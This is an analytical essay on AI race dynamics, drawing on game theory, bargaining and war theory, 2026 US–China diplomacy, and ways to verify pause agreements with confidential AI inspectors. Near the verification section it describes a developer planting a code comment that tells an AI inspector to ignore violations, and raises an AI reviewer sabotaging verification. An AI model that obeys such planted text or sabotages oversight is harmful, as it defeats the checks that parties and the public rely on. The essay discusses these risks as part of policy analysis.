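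3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

so holding back is better when 4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3. A developer who sees a 60 percent chance that its rival will hold back expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it races. At 75 percent the figures are 3.0 and 2.75, so it holds back. An assistant could stop this race just by building confidence, without changing what either developer wants.

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p. Holding back would be better only if p were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a developer who is certain that its rival will hold back would race, because racing is then worth 5 and holding back is worth 4. Reassurance therefore wouldn't stop the race. Something would have to change the payoffs, such as a large and likely penalty for cheating.

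Public support for a slowdown doesn't show which game the developers are in. In both games mutual restraint is worth 4 and mutual racing is worth 2, so a developer in either game could sincerely endorse rules that slowed everyone down. But a developer in the prisoner's dilemma would break those rules if it could get away with it.

The payoff from racing alone, T, doesn't have to be 3 or 5. If T is below 4, holding back is the better choice only if p > 2/(6 − T). That threshold is 67 percent when T is 3, 80 percent when T is 3.5 and 95 percent when T is 3.9. So a developer that finds racing alone only slightly worse than mutual restraint needs to be almost certain that its rival will hold back. If even one developer has a T above 4, it will race, and a rival that recognises this will race too.

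### What talk could change

Even in the assurance game, a promise to hold back is weak evidence of restraint. A developer that has decided to race still does better if its rival holds back (a payoff of 3 instead of 2), so it has a reason to make the same promise. The rival can work this out and may ignore the promise.

A mediator could do more by collecting conditional offers. Suppose company A will pause if at least one other company does, B and C will each pause if at least two others do, and D won't pause at all. None of them will pause first. A mediator that collected these offers privately could announce that A, B and C can pause together, since each would have two others pausing with it, which meets all three conditions. If their offers reflect what they really want, they have good reason to keep the deal as long as they expect the others to.

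Information about the danger could change developers' incentives to race. A 2023 article in TIME, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, argues that the usual comparison with an arms race is misleading because "the winner may be advanced AI itself". It compares developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person is tempted to sprint because somebody clumsier might sprint first.

To show this with the payoffs above, suppose racing alone is worth 5 if it goes well and 0 if it ends in disaster, and the other payoffs stay the same. A developer who puts the chance of disaster at 40 percent values racing alone at 3 and so is in an assurance game, while one who puts it at 10 percent values racing alone at 4.5 and keeps racing. But if a disaster is worth −20 instead of 0, even a 10 percent chance reduces the value of racing alone to 2.5.

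So two developers could disagree about which game they are in because they disagree about a fact. Credible evidence about accidents might then work where promises can't. An assistant could help the two sides examine that evidence together. But TIME points out that the decision-makers may want the fame or money more than the public does, so their payoffs can stay high when society's are low.

### Why rivals miss deals that both would prefer

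Political scientists have studied a similar problem in the causes of war. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, win or lose. Each expects 0.4 from war, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 0.4. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states would fail to find such a deal and considered three reasons. All three also apply to an AI race in which both sides lose more than they gain.

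The reason most relevant to a mediator is private information. States know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and they have an incentive to misrepresent both. AI companies bargaining over a pause would have the same incentive. A mediator can ease this problem under some conditions.

Rivals may also be unable to commit to a deal. Both may prefer one to a race, but each knows the other will have a reason to break it later. A developer could announce a pause but continue in secret. Or a deal could leave one side so far ahead that it no longer needed to keep its promises. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasons to advanced AI and argues that commitment problems in particular add to the risk of pre-emptive war.

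An AI mediator can do little on its own to hold each side to its commitments. It might split a 90-day pause into nine 10-day steps, so that a side that kept its word would lose at most ten days before it could respond to cheating. This works only if that side notices the cheating and ten days isn't enough for the other side to gain a decisive lead.

Finally, the stakes may be impossible to divide, since two companies can't both be first. The LessWrong essay explains that Fearon found this less convincing, because most conflicts involve several issues that the parties can trade, and they could even draw lots for the prize. An AI mediator should be useful here, because it could search for packages in which the company that gives up being first gets a share of the revenue or guaranteed access to the model. But the loser would have to trust the winner to keep the deal, so an indivisible prize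 mostly becomes a commitment problem. This is especially worrying if the prize is an AI powerful enough to make its owner immune to pressure.

### What a go-between can add

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, studied mediators who learn about a dispute only by talking to the parties. In their example, one country makes a single demand and the other either accepts it or fights. Suppose the disputed territory is worth 1, country 1 would win a war 40 percent of the time, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.1. Fighting would reduce country 2's payoff by either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only country 2 knows which.

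If country 1 demands 0.5 of the territory, country 2 accepts regardless of its costs. If country 1 demands 0.9, country 2 accepts only if its costs are high. With the larger demand, country 1 gets 0.9 half the time and a war worth 0.3 the other half, for an average of 0.6. This is more than the safe 0.5, so country 1 demands 0.9 and takes a 50 percent chance of war.

Now suppose country 2 can first tell country 1 what its costs are. If country 1 believed it, a country 2 with high costs would keep 0.5 of the territory by claiming low costs, but only 0.1 by telling the truth. It would therefore lie, so country 1 would ignore whatever country 2 said.

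A mediator doesn't help. If it passes on what country 2 says, country 2 has the same reason to lie to the mediator as to country 1. If the mediator keeps the information secret, country 2 can safely be honest, but country 1 learns nothing and makes the same demand as before.

Fey and Ramsay proved that a mediator can't help the parties reach any outcome they couldn't have reached by talking directly, in a broad class of crises where the parties are unsure about each other's costs and either side can refuse a settlement and fight. This is true whatever the mediator's preferences and however many private meetings it holds.

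The proof shows how two parties could imitate any mediator. At the same moment, each announces its private information and a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, which gives a random number that neither side can control alone. They use it to pick a settlement with the same probabilities the mediator would have used. If either side then departs from the plan, both reject the settlement. Neither side gains by departing, because every settlement in the plan is at least as good for each side as war.

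An AI mediator that only interviewed each government would be in this position, however well it wrote. The result, like the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem on buyers and sellers, assumes that nobody can check what the parties report.

### Where mediators can still help

The most important exception is a mediator with its own information. Fey and Ramsay describe a 1990 mission to India and Pakistan in which Robert Gates showed both governments American intelligence and war game results suggesting that neither would benefit from a war. An AI mediator could do something similar if it had independent evidence, for example about how dangerous a new kind of model was. The evidence would have to be something the parties couldn't easily find out for themselves, so summarising the news wouldn't be enough.

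The historical data support this exception fairly well. Fey and Ramsay report a 2008 study by Savun, which estimated that mediators had a 1.4 percent chance of success with no independent information and a 39.7 percent chance with a lot. However, Savun measured information by the mediator's embassies, trade and alliances with the parties, which also give a mediator influence, so some of the difference could come from pressure. Fey and Ramsay also reanalysed records of 688 disputes between 1937 and 1984 and found that mediators who only passed on information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended, while other kinds of mediation helped.

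The theorem also doesn't cover every kind of game. Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that mediators can improve results when the parties mainly need to coordinate, a situation closer to the assurance game and to the matching of conditional offers. They also mention related work that gets different results when the parties are unsure who would win, rather than how much harm fighting would do them. In that case, a mediator that keeps secrets can recommend terms without revealing to a strong party that its opponent is weak. This could matter a lot for AI developers, who hide how capable their unreleased models are as well as how badly they want a deal.

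A developer may also not know what a deal is worth to it. For example, a company might not know how much a 60-day pause would cost. In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) modelled a mediator who meets each party privately, helps it gradually discover the value of settling, and proposes terms. They found that this process can always reach an efficient settlement, but a one-off procedure can't. An AI assistant seems well suited to such repeated private conversations. It would help less with a government that already knew what it wanted and was hiding it.

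Real negotiators are also less calculating than the ones in these models. In an experiment that Fey and Ramsay cite, 212 students played out a border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Pairs with a mediator who only passed on messages reached agreement more often than pairs without one, although their average benefits may have been lower. The theorem doesn't predict the extra agreements. People miss deals through strategic lying, but also through confusion and anger, which a mediator can help with. Heads of state have more advisers than students, so they probably make fewer simple mistakes, but they surely make some.

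### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Better information can also do harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score wins.

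The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind whose AI succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means talent matters more than skimping on safety.

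Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's. In each, they looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ = 2.

| | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
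|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When no team knows anything, each faces the same tradeoff. If a team reduces its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth se, so the team gains seε/μ. But with n teams, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and it loses ε/n because those wins are now more dangerous. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). For two bitter enemies (e = 1) with μ = 2, this gives s = 1, so both take full precautions.

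A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, because it will probably lose if it doesn't. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety s. The second team could overtake it by reducing its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would then be roughly its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. The leader can therefore keep its place only if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the highest safety it can afford is

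s = Δ/e

or 1 if Δ is larger than e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the winner takes so few precautions that the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If the teams didn't know how close the race was, they wouldn't react to it.

Sharing more information can sometimes lower the risk. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent when each knows everyone's. The risk is lowest, at 50 percent, when teams know no one's capability, including their own, but that option has mostly disappeared. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI teams were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers today can test their own models and the ones their rivals release.

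The table also shows that trust can matter more than secrecy. Two bitter enemies who know only their own capabilities face a 33 percent risk. If they shared everything, the risk would fall to 23 percent if the process halved their enmity, but rise to 42 percent if their enmity stayed the same. Whether exchanging capability data lowers the risk therefore depends on whether the talks improve relations.

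Teams in this model can't make agreements, so it describes what happens when talks fail or never take place. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that coordination could let teams leave the dangerous equilibrium. A mediator should therefore share companies' intentions before their capabilities. For example, it could tell each company that the others would accept a 60-day pause, without revealing how good anyone's next model is. If the talks then collapsed, the companies would not have learned how close the race was. But checking whether a company has paused may require it to reveal some of what it was hiding.

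### What stopped rivals from agreeing in 2026

Real disputes don't come with stated payoffs, but we can roughly classify what blocks a deal. If the problem is a misunderstanding, accurate information is enough to remove it. If the problem is distrust, both sides would accept the deal once they had a reliable guarantee. If their interests conflict, at least one side would refuse even with a guarantee.

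The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September deals mainly with misunderstanding. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits, which was to meet by November. (SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.) The channel could prevent one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. This is valuable, and both sides want it whatever they think about the race. But it was not clear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

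China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the plan in its own statement, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Neither government agreed to slow anything down. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability more durable. If that effort succeeded, the channel could indirectly reduce distrust.

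The Shenzhen summit on 19 November is a better test because Trump and Xi were communicating about as well as two leaders can. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a hug at the airport and the leaders' third meeting of the year. Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026).

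This agreement was relatively easy because it didn't require either side to give up a lead. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition". The agreement was also vague. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. China's official account of the meeting, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), records both leaders calling for cooperation but describes no specific safety mechanism.

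On Monday of that week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. China can still buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, but nothing more advanced. Bessent told the same interviewer that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

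Some of this is distrust. If the United States wants the lead only because it fears cyberattacks, a reliable guarantee against them could in principle make the controls less necessary. But part of it looks like conflicting interest. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), and did not make this conditional on what China did. He also called the technology "almost completely good". A leader who believes that sees little danger in racing alone and expects to gain a lot from it. A serious accident or better evidence might change that belief, but a more skilful mediator probably would not.

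Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. This is weak evidence that China would accept a slowdown, because a country that is behind gains more from rules that hold back the country ahead. Xi also urged the same gathering to adopt AI more widely.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the chip controls can make the leader safer by increasing its lead, but they can also make it less safe by increasing enmity. If the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.8. If controls then raise the lead to 0.5 but enmity to 0.8, safety falls to about 0.63 and the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 37 percent. Nobody has measured these quantities for the United States and China, and the leader might not use its lead to improve safety at all.

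On trade, by comparison, the same two governments agreed on a framework to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods and extended their truce until 10 January 2027. Tariffs can be cut by small amounts, each side can see whether the other has cut them, and a truce of a few months limits what either can lose. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips, and that starting with something easy could build trust. That may be true, but warm relations and trade deals didn't stop the new chip controls.

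The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security shows what an agreement can look like when the most important rivals stay out. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

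The American absence fits the position Trump took in Shenzhen ten days later, so the most likely explanation is conflicting interests. The reasons for the other absences are less clear. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed slower development in September, so the company probably didn't object to such mild promises in principle. An AI mediator might have found wording that Google would sign. It could also have asked the signatories for more specific commitments, but they had good reason to keep their promises vague while rivals were absent.

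Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally looks more like distrust. A company in an assurance game would do this if it thought its rivals were unlikely to pause too. Amodei now supports a much longer wait for everyone than Anthropic accepts alone, which fits that reading. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also drop a unilateral pause and support a binding rule for everyone, because it too prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing.

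A more informative test would be a conditional promise that specifies how long a pause would last and what would start it. For example, Anthropic could publicly commit to a 60-day pause that would begin as soon as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta made the same commitment. If they did and Anthropic then found a reason not to pause, that would strongly suggest that a lack of confidence in the others had never been the problem.

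## Checking that rivals keep an agreement

In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone gives a developer 5 and mutual restraint gives it 4, so a developer gains by promising to pause and then carrying on in secret. Verification can remove that gain if cheaters are caught often enough and lose enough when caught.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, and a developer they catch loses 4, perhaps through fines or lost access to chips. Cheating on a rival that holds back is then worth, on average,

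5 − 4d

This is less than 4 when d is above 1/4, so even inspectors who miss most cheating could be enough to deter it. If a developer caught cheating lost only 2 instead of 4, d would have to be above 1/2, and if it lost less than 1, no inspection would be enough. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest developer with probability f, and it also loses 4, then d has to exceed f by more than 1/4.

Passing the threshold makes mutual restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. When d is 1/2, cheating is worth 3, the same as racing alone in the assurance game. Each developer then still needs to be more than 67 percent confident that its rival will hold back, assuming neither is penalized if both race. Even if detection is certain, it needs to be more than 40 percent confident. Verification can therefore turn a race that a mediator couldn't stop into one that a mediator might stop.

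Late detection may be useless, because the cheat could already have won. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model this by setting the value of mutual restraint at 1 and the value of winning the race at W. A race ends in catastrophe with probability c, and otherwise the first side to cheat wins with probability q. Losing is worth 0, as is catastrophe. The agreement is stable when

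W × (1 − c) × q < 1

If W is 1.5 and c is 10 percent, q has to stay below 74 percent for the agreement to hold. Fast detection keeps q close to 50 percent, because the other side can respond before it falls far behind. But if W is 2, the limit drops to 56 percent, leaving little room for slow detection. The model probably makes agreements look too stable, since most states would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe.

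It also shows why a leader might refuse to sign. With W at 1.5 and c at 10 percent, a country with an 80 percent chance of winning would expect 1.08 from racing, compared with 1 from restraint. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the country behind could offer concessions to make up the difference.

### What inspectors would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checks on declared uses of AI chips and checks for undeclared ones. For declared uses, inspectors check that developers trained and ran their models as they reported, and that the models pass the agreed tests. For undeclared uses, inspectors have to check that known data centres aren't being used for undeclared work and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

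| What to check | Work for people, hardware or satellites | Work an AI system could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Track each chip from the factory to a data centre | Compare production, sales and ownership records |
| Data centres | Take satellite images, measure power use, visit sites | Search the images and power records for likely sites |
| Training runs | Record network traffic, re-run parts of the training | Look for forbidden work in code and logs |
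| Model tests | Make sure the tested model is the one in use | Run the tests and report only the result |
| Research | Interview staff, protect whistleblowers | Review code and research plans |

Finding hidden data centres is the hardest part of checking an agreement, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites are harder to identify because they have the same cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner could deliberately hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They also estimate that a thorough search of ownership records would still leave around a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips unaccounted for.

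How much this matters depends on what the agreement bans. At about 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The hidden site would pass that limit in three days. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ operations. The hidden site would take eight years to reach that limit, but a site with 100,000 chips would take less than ten months.

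A ban on research would be much harder to verify than a pause in large training runs, because research is even easier to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips.

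Whistleblowers and interviews could help with every row of the table and need no new technology. But Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. As AI systems do more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so whistleblowing may become less effective while the need for it grows.

### A confidential AI inspector

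Developers have good reason to refuse ordinary inspections, because a rival's inspector could copy their models and code. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) proposes an AI inspector that two organisations hire together. They first agree on its questions. It then reads one side's confidential data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. Both sides receive its answers and its view of whether it had proper access and whether anyone tried to mislead it. The data is then deleted from its servers. This inspector could check a developer's claims against the developer's own records, whereas the AI that privately interviewed negotiators had to take their word for what they wanted.

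*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter version. The two sides approve the model, the exact prompt, the kind of data the model can read and the answers it can give. The model runs in a sealed environment and keeps no memory of what it has read. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' private data unsafely. The model reads the company's code and database but can answer only "YES" or "NO". In a pause agreement, the question might be whether any large training run continued after 1 March.

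*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) presents a prototype that can answer only true, false, unsure or error. It checked whether the code for 21 computer science papers did what the papers described. When Rowstron deliberately paired each codebase with the wrong paper, the system rejected every pair. Auditing a correct pair took 20 to 85 minutes. This is encouraging, but the code was already public and nobody was trying to fool the system. Rowstron also simulated the sealed hardware and used a model on an outside company's servers, so the test provides little evidence about security.

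Even very short answers can reveal secrets. Rowstron's system allows four possible answers, so each answer carries at most two bits of information and 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits. That is far too little to reconstruct a model, but a rival may want a much smaller secret. For example, nine yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the day of a given year on which a company plans to release its next model, because nine answers can distinguish 512 possibilities. Rivals should therefore agree on every question in advance, whereas Rowstron's system lets the questioner choose each one after seeing the previous answer.

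### What both sides would have to trust

Both sides would first have to trust the model. Shumailov and colleagues note that checking everything inside sealed hardware is practical only if the model and its software are open. But a cheat could download an open model and practise fooling it in private. The model also has to be accurate. When the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a colouring puzzle, it recognised only 14 percent of the correct ones. Today's models are far better, but if a model used for inspections made similar mistakes, most of the developers it accused would be honest. The two sides would therefore need to measure how often it raises false alarms before relying on it.

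The hardware is a harder problem between rival countries. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a working version of the sealed environment, built with Intel and Nvidia chips. These chips can keep data hidden from the computer's owner and sign a statement of which program ran. The sealed model could still reveal secrets in its answers, so Duddu and He added a second model to check and rewrite those answers. Their design assumes that everyone trusts the chip makers, but China would probably not accept a guarantee that depended on two American companies. The design also doesn't address most side-channel attacks, in which a spy works out secrets from clues such as a chip's power use.

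Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock itself if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of the finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, compared with 25 percent in the first example. But someone who needed to compromise only a few devices would almost certainly escape detection.

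The records also have to be genuine and complete. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It computes a hash of all the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors keep only the hashes, and the developer keeps the data. Later, the inspectors choose records at random, and a secure facility checks that they match the hashes and the work the developer declared. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks will find at least one false record with probability

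1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

The device splits the light in the optical cables so that the developer can see everything the inspectors receive. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side made.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies a similar idea to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The developer seals a record of the training before the auditor picks random steps to rerun. Otherwise, a developer who knew which steps the auditor would pick could falsify the others.

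These methods can't reveal work at a data centre that inspectors don't know about. A cheat will choose the easiest place to hide, so the average chance of detection is misleading. Suppose inspectors catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites but only 20 percent at hidden ones. Cheating at a hidden site is worth 5 − 4 × 0.2 = 4.2, so the agreement fails despite the AI inspector's success at declared sites. But if the hidden site is so small that racing there is worth only 4.5, cheating is worth 3.7 and the agreement can hold. Inspectors therefore don't have to find every hidden site, as long as the ones they miss are too small to matter much.

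Finally, the inspector has to resist deception. A developer could plant a comment in its code that tells the model to ignore violations. Rowstron accepts that this might work, but the system keeps a signed record of every file the model read, so the attempt would leave evidence. That might deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but probably not a government that expects to win the race before anyone examines the record. Scher also warns that both sides would need to know that an AI reviewing code isn't itself trying to sabotage the verification.

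### How ready the technology is

Researchers mostly agree that the human methods, but not the technical ones, are usable now. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a lot more research, a determined state could get around both the security features in chips and the devices attached to them. Forethought considers confidential monitoring technologically difficult and suggests starting with legal and financial audits.

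Estimates of how long this will take vary widely. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware methods and found that those most useful for a treaty were the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that measure their own computing will take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough of them are in use. That adds up to five and a half to eight years, which is probably too late for a pause meant to delay the next few models.

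Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration of their network device in a few months. Both estimates could be right, because adding a device to existing cables is much easier than replacing the world's AI chips. But rival governments would need much more than a demonstration before they trusted the device. The device makes it hard to take the results of secret training out of the data centre unnoticed, but it doesn't directly stop the training, so a developer could train a model during a 60-day pause and release it when the pause ended.

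Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about known data centres. They argue that existing proposals are technically sufficient there, because inspectors could cut the power if all other methods failed. This would stop forbidden training, but also every ordinary service that runs on the same chips. Few governments would sign an agreement that relied on power cuts for long, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider political or commercial obstacles.

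### When the wrong people can keep agreements

The main danger of these tools is that they would also help people whose agreements harm everyone else. Forethought gives price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots as examples, and warns that AI companies could collude against the rest of society.

Price-fixing cartels face much the same game as AI developers. All the members profit from high prices, but each can gain by secretly undercutting the others. None can sue over a broken promise, because the deal is illegal. A confidential AI inspector could read every member's sales records and report only whether someone had cheated. This would raise d for the cartel just as it would for a pause agreement. Deleting the records afterwards would also leave less evidence for prosecutors. Coup plotters have a similar problem, since each needs to know that the others are committed and aren't informers.

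Forethought replies that developers should choose designs that favour defence. It argues that someone will build these tools anyway, so careful people should start early and influence which versions spread. It also thinks the benefits are very large, partly because better coordination could help the rest of society resist cartels and coups, but it calls the overall balance an open question.

This reply is weakest when applied to the confidential inspector. The tools Forethought considers least open to misuse are transparent facilitation and widely shared software for analysing how institutions' rules will work, and neither depends on secrecy. Forethought warns about confidential tools, the kind a pause agreement would need most.

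Some designs would reduce the risk. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting verification to very large amounts of computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Governments could also require the agreement to be public, with only the evidence kept secret. Criminals could still remove such rules from a general-purpose AI inspector, because software is easy to copy and change. A device that checks traffic at a large data centre would be far less useful to them, which is a good reason to develop that kind of verification first.

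## Choosing between cooperation tools and other ways to relieve the pressure

People who want better cooperation tools disagree about how much the tools can do. Some hope that a well-coordinated society could put off the hardest technical problems of AI safety, while others see the tools as one useful project among several.

### What the main advocates propose

*'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* (Douglas, 2025) makes the boldest case for cooperation tools. Douglas argues that because hardly anyone wants the world to end, people would bring that about only by reasoning or coordinating badly. If collective reasoning and coordination passed some level, humanity could remove most of the extinction risks it creates and postpone the alignment problem (how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend) for as long as it needed to. Douglas thinks reaching that level might deserve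 higher priority than technical work on alignment.

A commenter objected that humanity might also fail because it didn't understand something important in time. If everyone wrongly believed that a new model was safe, good coordination would only help them build it together. Douglas accepted that the argument left a lot out, and settled on the more feasible aim of a society good enough at solving problems to keep up with new ones.

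Forethought's 2025 essay, by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, is more modest and treats coordination tools as one of three groups of useful applications. The other two are tools that help people see what is coming, such as forecasting systems, and tools aimed at a specific danger, such as automated alignment research. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt care most about getting protective tools into use before the dangers they address, which even a small speed-up could achieve. They want about 30 percent of the people working on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) to focus on these kinds of applications now. 80,000 Hours is less sure that so many people should make this move.

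The physicist Anthony Aguirre would combine cooperation tools with a ban on AI that is autonomous, general and superhumanly capable all at once. Under the proposal in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, developers could still build "Tool AI", which stays under human control because it lacks at least one of those properties. Aguirre lists mediation between large groups among its uses.

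Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, questions the goal of the AI race. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a talk in which he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, in democracies, religions and other groups that can do what no individual can. He thinks AI should extend these groups, partly by helping people build common knowledge (facts that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows). Asked whether East or West would win at AI, Weyl answered that in a race towards a wall, the winner is the one who swerves. This argument will persuade only governments that believe the race leads to disaster, so a government that expects to gain from winning will keep racing.

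Douglas's plan fails if the tools don't work well enough. Aguirre's plan depends mainly on governments enforcing a ban, so weak tools would only make life under the ban less good. But several governments would first have to agree on the ban, which is one of the hardest cooperation problems.

### Objections to the strategy as a whole

Many people doubt that new technology can solve coordination problems. *Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion...?*, an earlier forum post, speculated that AI might transform how people share information before it could rapidly improve itself. One commenter replied that humans have worked on coordination problems for a very long time, so these may be the last problems anyone solves.

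The internet is a discouraging precedent for cooperation tools. A commenter on Douglas's essay guessed that someone in 1980 would have expected the internet to improve coordination far more than a language model like Claude 4 would, yet it made things both better and worse. Another commenter, who went online in the early 1990s, remembered the internet as surprisingly cooperative and said the decline began after Facebook started optimising for engagement and learned that rage increased it. AI mediators could get worse in a similar way. Participants in the charity experiment liked the least talkative facilitator least, so a company that tuned its facilitator for good ratings might well make it talk too much.

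Douglas also expects today's language models to have mixed effects by default, but sees some advantages over the internet. Power over AI is concentrated in a few companies, whose heads are, on average, at least somewhat worried about causing extinction. Helping a few powerful people make decisions should also be easier than repairing public debate. This is a fairly good reply for the narrow version of the proposal, in which the rivals themselves use the tools. The broad version depends on whole societies adopting them, so it faces the same commercial pressures as social media did.

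Better coordination within groups could also worsen conflict between them. Another commenter asked Douglas why the strategy wouldn't produce a few factions that were peaceful internally but "at each other's throats". This is a serious worry because allies will agree on a shared mediator much more easily than enemies will, so the early benefits would go mostly to cooperation within each bloc.

80,000 Hours answers a similar objection by arguing that few people are truly malicious, that most harmful decisions are mistakes, and that wide access can stop any one group from gaining a dangerous advantage. But factions can fight without malice if each sees the other as a threat, and wide access would make them evenly matched but no friendlier. Careful design seems more promising. Community Notes, which a commenter on Douglas's essay called probably the most successful recent technology of this kind,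 rewards only agreement between people on opposing sides. Funders could apply the same principle by prioritizing tools that both factions would use over tools that make one faction more efficient.

### People who would rather take the risk

Some people want fast progress even though they understand the danger. Douglas counts this among the irreconcilable differences in values, since a person may accept a substantial risk from misaligned AI for a better chance that automated research will save their family.

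To see why discussion might not help, suppose racing would produce a cure in five years with a 10 percent chance of a fatal disaster on the way, while restraint would take ten years with a 1 percent chance. The table shows each person's chance of living to receive the cure.

| | Race | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill person (15 percent chance of dying each year) | 40% | 19% |
| Healthy person (0.2 percent chance of dying each year) | 89% | 97% |

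Both people are reasoning correctly from the same facts but want opposite policies, so a mediator can't resolve the conflict by explaining one side to the other.

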